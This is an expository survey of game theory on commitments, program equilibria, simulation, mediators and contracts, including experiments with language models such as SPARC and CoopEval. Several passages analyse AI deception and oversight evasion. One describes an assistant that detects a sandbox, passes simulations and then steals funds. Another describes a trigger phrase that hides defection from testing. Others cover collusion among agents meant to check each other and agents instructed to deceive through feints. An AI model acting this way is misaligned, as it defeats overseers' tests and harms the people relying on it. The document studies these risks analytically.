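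These results do not yet provide a practical method. In 2021, Barasz and co-authors added a note that nobody had yet proved versions of their results for programs with limited resources. Duclaux and colleagues describe searching every proof up to a given length as impractical. Instead of running these searches, they used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove how their programs behave.

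### Recognising a defector some of the time

An inspection quick enough to use will make mistakes. The following calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how accurate it has to be in the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, P = 1, T = 3 and S = 0.

Each player submits a program that inspects the other's, cooperates if the other passes as the same kind of program, and defects if it fails. Suppose Row instead submits a program that always defects. Column's program recognises the defector with probability *p* and defects, and otherwise it cooperates. Row expects

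(1 − *p*)T + *p*P,

compared with R for submitting the cooperative program. Row has no reason to switch if

*p* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right side is 1/2, so the inspection has to succeed at least half the time. This is because Row gains 1 if Column's program misses its defection and loses 1 if the program detects it. If the temptation payoff were 11 instead of 3, the inspection would have to succeed at least nine times in ten.

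An inspection can also reject a program that it should have accepted. Suppose each program misreads a true copy with probability *e*, independently of the other. Two honest players then each cooperate with probability 1 − *e*, and each expects 2 − *e*. A player who always defects expects 3 − 2*p*, as before. Honesty is at least as good if

*p* ≥ (1 + *e*)/2.

| Chance *e* of misreading a true copy | Payoff of two honest players | Lowest *p* that deters defection |
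|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A stricter inspection usually catches more defectors but also rejects more honest copies. It strengthens deterrence if *p* rises by more than half as much as *e*, but the extra false alarms lower honest players' average payoff. Whether the two programs err independently makes no difference here. If they always misread each other at the same time, both would get 1 instead of 2 with probability *e*, which still averages 2 − *e*. The average is the same because T + S equals R + P. In games where these sums differ, it would matter whether the errors coincide.

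The ε-grounded Fair Bot fits the same formula. It cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so *p* is 1 − ε. Its copies never misread each other.

The calculation treats *p* as a fixed number, which is its main weakness. A player who wants to defect can choose among many defecting programs and will submit the one least likely to fail inspection. An inspection that catches 90% of ordinary defecting programs gives no protection if even one always passes.

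### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues model this problem by specifying what each program reveals. The players choose from a finite set of programs that both of them know. A *transparency map* assigns to every program a belief, which is a list of probabilities over the whole set. Column's program receives only the belief assigned to the program Row submits. For example, the map might assign the belief "half likely to be DupocBot, half likely to be a program that always defects" to both of those programs. The players are in an ordinary program game if the map identifies every program exactly, and back in the base game if it reveals nothing because every program is assigned the same belief.

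A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. That is, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent as the original and plays that action when it receives that belief.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs are exactly the base game's equilibria in definite actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

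1. Take any equilibrium pair of programs, and suppose that Row's program plays *a* and Column's plays *b*.
2. Let *x* be the action that gives Row the most against *b*. Row can submit a substitute that looks the same and plays *x*.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*, and Row gets the base-game payoff of *x* against *b*.
4. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, this can't be more than Row was already getting, so *a* was already a best response to *b*.
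5. The same argument applies to Column, so *a* and *b* form an equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, players can reproduce any such base-game equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore what they observe.

A weaker condition would be enough to undermine a particular agreement. If two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can gain by switching to a single defecting program that Column can't distinguish from the original. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where some deviations are visible and others are not, which is probably the usual situation.

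To study that middle ground, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. With the payoffs they used (R = 2, P = 0, T = 3 and S = −1), the detection formula gives a threshold of one third instead of one half. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, a model known as *replicator dynamics*.

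When programs could identify each other exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose DupocBot with a probability of at least one ninth.

With partial transparency, a program has to act on a belief about who its opponent is, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a *caution* level. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if its belief assigns at least 80% probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes. One set of maps made it hard to tell apart programs that behaved alike, and the other made it hard to tell apart programs with similar source code.

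Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behaviour-based maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behaviour-based maps and 0.07 for maps based on source code. If programs required certainty before cooperating, cooperation needed full transparency. Caution protects a program from disguised defectors, but it also means that honest programs have to reveal more.

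The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of eight programs. They also depend on a convention for handling unresolved cases, where a proof may be too long to find. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no single threshold above which it always did. In Duclaux and colleagues' main application, AI agents are supposed to check one another, so cooperation between them amounts to collusion and a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

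### Commitments seen through noise

The programs described so far use a fixed rule to respond to what they observe. A player who instead decides how to respond after making an observation can dismiss it as a mistake. Kyle Bagwell argued in his 1995 paper *Commitment and Observability in Games* that this can destroy the value of a commitment.

The earlier game, in which Column decides whether to rely on Row, shows why. Both get 2 if Row honours the trust, Row gets 3 and Column 0 if Row abuses it, and both get 1 if Column stays away. Suppose Row first commits to honouring or abusing the trust, and Column then receives a report of Row's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the report were always right, Row would commit to honouring the trust and get 2.

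There is no equilibrium in which Row is certain to commit to honour. Column would know Row's commitment, so it would treat a report of "abuse" as an error and rely on Row anyway. Row could then commit to abuse and get 3. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcome is that Row commits to abuse and Column stays away, however small the chance of error. Bagwell showed that, in a broad class of games, if there is any noise in the report, the equilibria without randomising have the same outcomes as if the second player had seen nothing.

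In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied that the result disappears once players may randomise. They showed that these games also have a mixed equilibrium that approaches the outcome under perfect observation as the noise shrinks, and they argued that players have good reason to select it. With the payoffs above, Row commits to honour 99% of the time in this equilibrium. Column always relies on Row after a good report, and does so about 49% of the time after a bad one. Because Row occasionally commits to abuse, a bad report is now as likely to be true as false, so Column has a reason to take it seriously. Row expects a payoff of about 1.99 and Column about 1.98, almost as much as with perfect observation.

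Programs avoid Bagwell's problem in a different way. In the detection calculation, Column's program defects whenever the inspection fails, even if Column suspects a false alarm. If Column removed this response, Row's program would probably detect the change when it inspected Column's. Noise then reduces the payoff from 2 to 2 − *e*, but cooperation continues. Bagwell's argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that one side commits while the other remains free to interpret what it sees.

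### Commitments that nobody sees

Economists have also asked whether a commitment can work when the other side cannot see it. They usually study a principal who hires an agent under secret instructions. Michael Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that secret contracts do little to commit a principal, who can always give the agent whatever instructions suit the principal best. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai answered in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) that secret delegation can still change the outcome of an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse.

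Suppose the sum to be divided is 10 and the proposer must offer a whole number. A responder who decides in person will accept 1, because the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers 1. If the responder instead sends an agent with fixed instructions that the proposer can't see, the offer depends on what the proposer expects those instructions to be. A proposer who expects the agent to refuse anything below 5 offers 5. The agent accepts, so the responder loses nothing by having given strict instructions, and neither side has a reason to change. But if the proposer expects a lenient agent and offers 1, an agent with strict instructions refuses and the responder gets nothing. Secret instructions therefore make an offer of 5 possible, but the responder can't secure it by issuing strict ones, because the proposer doesn't see them.

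The two positions are closer than they look. An offer of 5, backed by a threat to refuse less, is already a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game without agents. Theorists usually dismiss it because a responder facing a low offer would accept. An agent with fixed instructions removes that objection, even if the instructions are secret, but does not create a new equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so secret instructions cannot make cooperation an equilibrium. A commitment to cooperate there has to be visible to the other side.

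### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In the paper's example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice cannot simulate the assistant, she keeps her money in the bank.

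Bobble then shares some of the source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and see what it would do. Bobble still cheats sometimes, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, which would tempt Bobble to cheat. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, while both get nothing if Alice walks away. Walking away remains an equilibrium, because Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects Bobble to cheat.

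A cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest but does not make Alice check more often. In equilibrium, Alice checks just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and cheating, and that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble cheats just often enough to make the simulation worth its price to Alice, so if it costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble cheats *c*% of the time. Once the price passes $20,000, Alice does better by walking away, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

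Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players in games of this type, where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. It would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their simulator always chooses its best response to what it learns, and defection is the best response to any move. Column would instead have to commit to rewarding cooperation, as the Fair Bot does. Kovařík and colleagues also give an example in which simulation makes both players worse off, because cooperation depended on the simulated player's privacy.

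The model assumes that Bobble's assistant either can't tell when it is running in the sandbox or can't act on that knowledge. An assistant that could do both would pass every simulation and then take the money.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can interpret code that a text comparison or a proof search could not handle. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well the models predict what a strategy will do. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a program's code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner checked each prediction by running the program.

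They removed comments and replaced class names so that a model could not rely on a label such as "TitForTat". In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters. The best model, o4-mini, predicted 88.0% of the programs correctly when only the class names were replaced and 84.2% when every name was. Some weaker models depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

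If o4-mini made errors at the same rate on cooperative and uncooperative programs in the hardest version, *p* would be 0.84 and *e* would be 0.16. The detection formula then requires a *p* of only 0.58. This comparison overstates the model's ability, though, because none of the programs was written to fool it. A player also has to predict whether the program will cooperate with the player's own program, which is harder than the question the model was asked. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably read code better.

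In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Each program received the opponent's source code as input, and each agent could read its opponent's code from the previous stage before writing a new program. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

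The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs and found that only the deceptive agents regularly used feints, which are programs that mainly serve to mislead a reader. Agents instructed to avoid deception lost only a moderate number of points to the others, and they mostly responded with defensive code. In a population model based on the average scores, agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive agents was stable.

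The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted by rewriting their programs between stages and responding to the opponent's earlier moves. GPT-4o found no link between an agent's new program and the opponent's previous one in only 9.9% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need no access to code. Ten rounds give players a chance to retaliate, so the experiment can't show that readable programs would sustain cooperation in a game played once.

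### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces the code with ordinary English. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient or keeps it all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for that recipient. The utility of an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so keeping 60 gives a utility of 4.11, receiving 30 gives 3.43, and receiving nothing gives 0.

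Each of nine strategies faced every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Always Share and Always Take were the simplest. Mirror shares if the recipient would share with it. Cooperation Coalition shares with cooperative strategies but takes from defectors and from strategies that support defectors. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer.

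Mirror scored highest with 59.06 points, followed by Cooperation Coalition with 59.01, Chivalry with 57.65 and Always Share with 48.08. Always Take came last with 40.43 because only Always Share gave it anything. The top three were the only strategies for which no alternative did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Cooperation Coalition and Chivalry still took from each other, because their rules differ on how to treat unconditional sharers. Each read the other's document correctly, so better observation would not have helped.

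Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, and the disagreements all concerned borderline cases. Having a model read the documents is much more robust than comparing their texts, since a paraphrase would rarely change the decision. But agreement between models shows only that they read the documents in the same way. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their texts, so although the model chose to share, a different reader could correctly choose to take.

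A strategy loses a great deal when others misunderstand it. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, while a recipient who is refused a share loses 3.43, about five times as much. Authors therefore have a strong incentive to write documents that others will read as cooperative. But clear writing doesn't always prevent trouble. Claude Fable 5's safety filters wrongly blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry's harmless document, and another model had to decide them.

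The tournament rules banned secret handshakes between strategies, and none of the nine documents tried to manipulate the model that read it. More importantly, the model followed the exact document that the other side had seen. Glass notes that outside the game, an observer would have to investigate an agent's strategy, and the agent might be trying to look good to the observer.

### Agents whose behaviour lies in their weights

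A deployed agent's source code can be readable and still reveal little about what the agent will do. The code typically assembles a prompt, sends it to a language model and carries out the reply. If it asks the model whether to cooperate, the answer depends on the prompt and on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions.

Attestation can show Column which weights and code Row is using, which is enough if Column's rule is to cooperate only with identical agents. But agents that serve different companies will usually have different instructions, even if they use the same model, so the rule would reject nearly all of them. Proof search may not help either, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will output.

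Simulation works on programs that nobody can interpret, so it is the more natural method for language models. To predict Row's agent exactly, Column would need its weights, its full prompt and the random numbers it will use. Row may have good reason to keep the prompt private, for instance if it states the highest price Row would pay. Without the prompt, Column can only test the agent on examples.

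Duclaux and colleagues observe that if an opponent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on every other input without being noticed. Testing deters defection only if the agent can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. Suppose Row's agent defects only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase turns up in one test in 10,000. A hundred tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the defection, far short of the 50% that the detection formula requires. Column would need about 6,900 tests to reach 50%, and no number of tests would reveal the defection if Row chose a phrase that never appeared in them. Duclaux and colleagues expect that methods for examining a model's internal computations will help other agents predict its behaviour, but their results concern small programs.

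A language model can avoid much of the difficulty by writing a short program in ordinary code that chooses its action, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. A reader then no longer has to predict the action from the model's weights. This works only if neither the model nor its owner can replace the program or override its output afterwards.

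## Whether a player may refuse to commit

Some commitment models let a player refuse to commit, and others do not. For example, a spouse may come to a divorce without a lawyer, or a company may send an agent that keeps all its options open, and the opponent then has no commitment to read. The models also differ in what happens to the player who refuses.

### Neutral devices

Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices *voluntary* for a player if it leaves that player free to play the base game as it stands. For every action *s* that the player has in the base game, the set must contain a neutral device *n*(*s*) that meets two conditions:

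1. *Unconditioned play:* *n*(*s*) plays *s* whatever device the opponent chooses.
2. *Private play:* each of the opponent's devices responds to *n*(*s*) exactly as it responds to *n*(*s*′), where *s*′ is any other action.

The first condition lets the player choose the action. The second keeps that choice hidden, as in the base game, where both players act at the same time and cannot react to each other.

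The divorce example meets both conditions. The table below shows the actions that the response function *R* assigns to each pair of choices, where C is cooperative and A is aggressive. The first letter in each cell is the row spouse's action.

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | C, C | A, A | A, C | A, A |
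| **Tough lawyer** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | C, A | C, A | C, C | C, A |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |

The last two rows are the neutral devices. In each, the first letter is the same in every column, so a spouse without a lawyer always takes the action they chose. The second letters of the two rows match in every column, so the other side's action doesn't depend on that choice. For instance, a flexible lawyer is aggressive towards both kinds of unrepresented spouse.

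A neutral device therefore hides the player's action but not the fact that the player has not committed. A flexible lawyer, for example, turns aggressive on seeing that the other spouse has no lawyer. The devices in the commitment folk theorem also detect a refusal to commit. A player who refuses submits a blank instead of a plan, and since a blank never counts as a match, the opponent's device plays its fallback action.

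*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier draft of the same paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, contrasts their approach with implementation theory. In that branch of economics, a designer with authority over the players replaces a game that has bad equilibria with a new one they must play. Voluntary devices only add options to the original game.

### Refusal in the other models

The closest thing to a neutral device in a program game is a constant program, which only specifies an action. Tennenholtz writes the two simplest as DO(coop) and DO(defect). They meet the first condition because they play the same action against every opponent, but they fail the second because the other program can read which action that is.

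A player can be worse off when its opponent can read its program. In the earlier game between a trend-setter and a copier, a trend-setter who submits the program "style A" may face a program that reads it and also plays style A, which leaves the trend-setter with 1. With neutral devices, the trend-setter could choose a style at random and expect at least 2. In a program game, the trend-setter's program has to make the random choice itself, so that the copier's program can read the odds but not the result.

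Readability can also protect a player. A flexible lawyer treats every unrepresented spouse as aggressive. A program, however, could recognise DO(coop) as harmless and cooperate with it, even though the program's owner would earn more by defecting.

A player who submits no valid program incurs the heavy penalty mentioned earlier. Tennenholtz introduces the penalty to exclude faulty programs from the analysis, not to punish refusal, but the model has no other rule for a player who declines to submit a program.

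Refusing a mediator or a contract meets both conditions, since a player who stays out still picks its own action and nobody can react to that action. Tewolde and colleagues similarly require a cooperation mechanism to leave players able to act as they would in the base game and to add no outside payoffs.

| | How a player refuses | Does it play its own action? | Is that action hidden? | What the refusal triggers |
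|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitment-device games** | Chooses a neutral device | Yes | Yes | The opposing device's response to neutral devices |
| **Program games** | Submits a constant program | Yes | No | Whatever the other program does on reading it |
| **Mediated games** | Does not delegate | Yes | Yes | The mediator's rule for the remaining players |
| **Contract models** | Vetoes the contract | Yes | Yes | The base game, for everyone |

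The assumption in the last column has the most influence on what players will agree to, because a player compares an agreement with what it expects to get by refusing, and its payoff from refusing depends on how the others play afterwards.

### What a refuser can expect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who refuses to commit gets 1 whether the other side punishes the refusal or returns to the base game, because the punishment is defection and both players defect in the base game's only equilibrium. The two responses have different results in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight.

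| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver's best reply is to go straight if the other swerves, for a payoff of 4, and to swerve if the other goes straight, for a payoff of 1. The game therefore has two equilibria in definite actions, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. If Column swerves with probability *q*, Row expects 1 + 2*q* from swerving and 4*q* from going straight. These are equal when *q* is one half, and each driver then expects 2. Row's expected payoff in the base game is therefore 1, 2 or 4, depending on the equilibrium.

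Row's minmax payoff is 1. Column can hold Row to it by going straight, since Row's best answer is to swerve.

Suppose the drivers could agree that both will swerve, which gives each of them 3. With commitment devices, each chooses the plan "both swerve", with going straight as the fallback if the plans don't match. If Row chooses a neutral device instead, Column's device goes straight and Row gets at most 1, so Row has no reason to refuse. The same fallback would make Row accept any plan that gives it at least 1.

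Suppose the agreement is a contract that takes effect only if both sign. If Row refuses, the drivers play the base game, and Row's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium they play.

| What follows Row's refusal | Row's payoff | Does Row accept "both swerve"? |
|---|---|---|
| Column's device is already set to go straight | 1 | Yes |
| The contract lapses, and Column goes straight | 1 | Yes |
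| The contract lapses, and both randomise | 2 | Yes |
| The contract lapses, and Column swerves | 4 | No |

If Row is confident that Column would swerve, no agreement about actions alone can give Row more than refusing would. Row can get as much as 4 only if Row goes straight and Column swerves, and Row already expects that outcome without an agreement.

A contract with payments can still help when Row expects Column to give way after a refusal. Both drivers swerve, which raises their total payoff from 5 to 6, and Column pays Row between 1 and 2. Row then gets at least 4 and Column at least 1, so neither does worse than without the contract. But if each driver expects the other to give way after a refusal, both refuse the contract, go straight and get 0.

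An older theorem about delegation shows how much the choice of fallback matters. According to Kalai and colleagues, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai proved in 1991 that players who act through agents can reach any combination of definite actions that gives both players more than some base-game equilibrium in definite actions. Mutual swerving doesn't qualify, because one driver gets 4 in each such equilibrium. The game of the trend-setter and the copier has no equilibrium in definite actions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The commitment folk theorem covers both games because its fallback for every agreement is the minmax payoff.

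### Why the punishment has to be in place first

Column's device holds Row to a payoff of 1 only because Column chose its fallback before learning that Row would refuse. Suppose Column could wait until Row had refused and made clear that it would go straight. Column would then get 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so it would swerve, and Row would get 4. If Row foresees this, Column's threat to go straight has no effect.

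Because Column's device already contains the fallback, Column's car will go straight whatever Row does, so Row's best choice is to swerve. The risk for Column is that Row miscalculates and also goes straight, in which case both get 0. Column accepts that risk to make refusal unattractive to Row.

Column might go straight after a refusal even without a device. Row swerving and Column going straight is an equilibrium of the base game, so if both drivers expect it, neither gains by deviating. But the outcome then depends on what the drivers expect of each other, and Row may expect something else.

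In the model by Kalai and colleagues, players choose their devices simultaneously, so nobody can learn of a refusal before choosing a fallback. A mediator can punish refusal in the same way, because its rule is public before anyone decides whether to delegate. In Chicken, a mediator would swerve for both drivers if both delegate, and if only one delegates, it would go straight on that driver's behalf.

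A contract that needs every signature can't require one party to punish another for refusing to sign, because it binds nobody until everyone has signed. Column would first have to make a separate, unilateral commitment to go straight unless Row signs.

With more than two players, those who have committed can also coordinate their response to a player who refuses. Kalai and colleagues note that their method extends to this case if the punishing players choose their actions by a lottery they control jointly.

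When a set of devices is voluntary, a player who refuses to commit keeps its choice of action, but the player can thus still end up worse off than if the devices did not exist. For example, a Row that would have got 4 in the base game gets 3 if the drivers use the devices to swerve together, and 1 if it refuses.

### Payment offers that nobody can refuse

Removing the right to refuse can also make agreement harder. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) study players who can make binding offers of payment before a game starts, with amounts that depend on what the players do. Each player makes its own offers, and the recipient cannot refuse them. Jackson and Wilkie show that the outcome is not always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracting costs nothing. In particular, Tewolde and colleagues report that such offers do not bring about cooperation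 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The payoffs used so far are a borderline case, so suppose the temptation payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, with the others still at 2, 1 and 0. Each player offers to pay the other 1.6 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.5 − 1.6 = 1.9, which is less than 2. A player who cooperates against a defector gets the payment of 1.6, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so the offers seem to solve the problem.

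But Row can do better by changing its offer. It keeps Column's promise of 1.6 and replaces its own with two different ones. It will pay Column 1.1 if Column cooperates while Row defects, and it will pay Column 2 if Row itself cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.6, 2.4 | −0.4, 3.9 |
| **Row defects** | 2.4, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

With the second promise, Row penalizes its own cooperation, so everyone can see that Row will defect. Column then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Row ends up with 2.4 instead of 2 by committing to exploit Column and paying it just enough to cooperate.

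Whatever definite offer one player makes, the other can design a reply of this kind that earns almost 2.5 or more. No pair of definite offers can give both players that much, because the game never yields more than 4 in total. Mutual cooperation with certainty is therefore not an equilibrium.

With the original temptation payoff of 3, Row earns just under 2 from its scheme, so it gains nothing. Offers can then support cooperation if each player promises the other exactly 1, although both are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If each promises more than 1, either player can reduce its promise slightly and pay less without losing the other's cooperation.

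Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ran an experiment in which players could make only a simpler kind of offer, a promise to pay the other player for cooperating. Unlike Row above, they could not penalise themselves for cooperating. In one of their games, mutual cooperation gives 10 to Player 1 and 13 to Player 2, and mutual defection gives them 7 and 6. If only one player defects, the defector gets 13 as Player 1 or 15 as Player 2, and the cooperator gets 2.

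Player 1 gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by defecting against a defector, while Player 2 gains 2 and 4. If Player 1 is promised 4 for cooperating and Player 2 is promised 3, each prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still to defect against a defector. These payments turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game, where each player wants to do what the other does. Charness and colleagues point out that in the unequal versions they studied, every pair of payments that could lead to cooperation has this effect. They also cite Ziss's 1997 proof that the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium for certain Prisoner's Dilemmas.

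Yamada (2003) and Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) later looked for ways around the problem. Tewolde and colleagues mention two: requiring players to accept a contract before it takes effect, and building up payments in increments.

If offers require acceptance, the players can return to the base game by refusing to sign. Suppose the offers above take effect only if both players sign the whole package, and each expects the other to sign only the balanced one, with 1.6 on both sides. If Row substitutes its own scheme, neither signs, both defect and Row gets 1 instead of 2. This deterrent is weak because Column would get 1.1 under Row's scheme and only 1 without it. Column refuses because it expects Row not to sign either, so its own signature would change nothing.

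If only Row can make proposals, as in the contract model by Christoffersen and colleagues, Row has no reason to use the scheme. Mutual cooperation with a signing fee gives Row a payoff of 3, more than the 2.4 it gets by defecting. When the recipient can refuse, the proposer must leave the recipient at least its base-game payoff, so the proposer earns the most by making the total payoff as large as possible.

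Building payments up in small steps limits how far one player can change the game before the other responds. Suppose each round allows only small additional promises and both players must agree to continue. If Row starts writing promises like those above, Column sees them while they are still small and can stop the process. Defection beats cooperation by at least 1 in the original game, so as long as the promises shift payoffs by less than that, both players still defect and get about 1, and Row gains little by trying to exploit Column. In later rounds, the promises are large enough to change how the players act, and whether the threat of stopping deters Row depends on what each player expects to happen after the process stops.

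### CoopEval and its fallback

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues gave language models the option to refuse both mediators and contracts. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benchmark uses three other games:

- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the dearer one gets the cheaper price minus 2.
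- In the Trust Game, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally among all three.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both mediators and contracts. If a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the base game does, the players can reach those better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

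For mediation, the proof works as follows:

1. Every player proposes the same mediator. It plays the better actions if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium on behalf of those who did.
2. Every player votes for this mediator and no other, and delegates only to it.
3. A player who refuses to delegate faces opponents who all play the old equilibrium. Its best response is to play its own part, so it gets the old equilibrium payoff, which is less than it gave up.

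With contracts, the players propose that each player who does its part receives a large payment from each of the others. If any player does not accept, they all return to the old equilibrium.

The fallback is a Nash equilibrium, so once the contract has lapsed, each player follows it out of self-interest without needing to be bound. Relying on such a fallback narrows the result. In Chicken, if the fallback is the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, the theorem covers mutual swerving because it gives each driver 3, compared with 2 from the fallback. It does not cover plans that would give one driver 1.5, although the commitment folk theorem does. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the older folk theorems are more powerful outside standard social dilemmas.

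In the four CoopEval games, the two kinds of fallback give each player the same payoff, because each game has only one equilibrium and it gives every player exactly their minmax payoff. The experiment can therefore test whether models accept useful agreements, but not whether the threat of punishment would make them accept agreements they would otherwise turn down.

### Proposing, voting and refusing

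The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played every combination of opponents three times, making more than 50,000 decisions.

Under mediation, each model proposed a rule that set an action for each possible number of delegating players. The mediator observed only how many players had delegated, and it played the same action for all of them. Under contracts, each model proposed how many points a player would receive from the others, or give to them, for each action. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, under contracts, whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if every player signed. Tewolde and colleagues added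 the vote because players choosing among several similar proposals might fail to settle on the same one.

Scores run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning** | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning** | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
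| **GPT-5.2** | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediators both recovered most of the gain from cooperation. By comparison, the models averaged 0.59 when they played the same opponent repeatedly, and 0.32 or less when they played changing opponents whose past play they could see.

The gap between mediation and contracts comes almost entirely from the Public Goods Game, where models reached 47% of the cooperative gain with mediators and 88% with contracts. In the other three games, the two mechanisms were within about five percentage points of each other. Refusal does more harm with three players. If one player stays out and the mediator still contributes for the other two, the refuser gets 2, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. To avoid rewarding refusal, the mediator has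 to stop contributing as soon as anyone refuses, so one reluctant player ends cooperation for all three. One refusal also ends cooperation under a contract that needs three signatures, but the models refused contracts less often.

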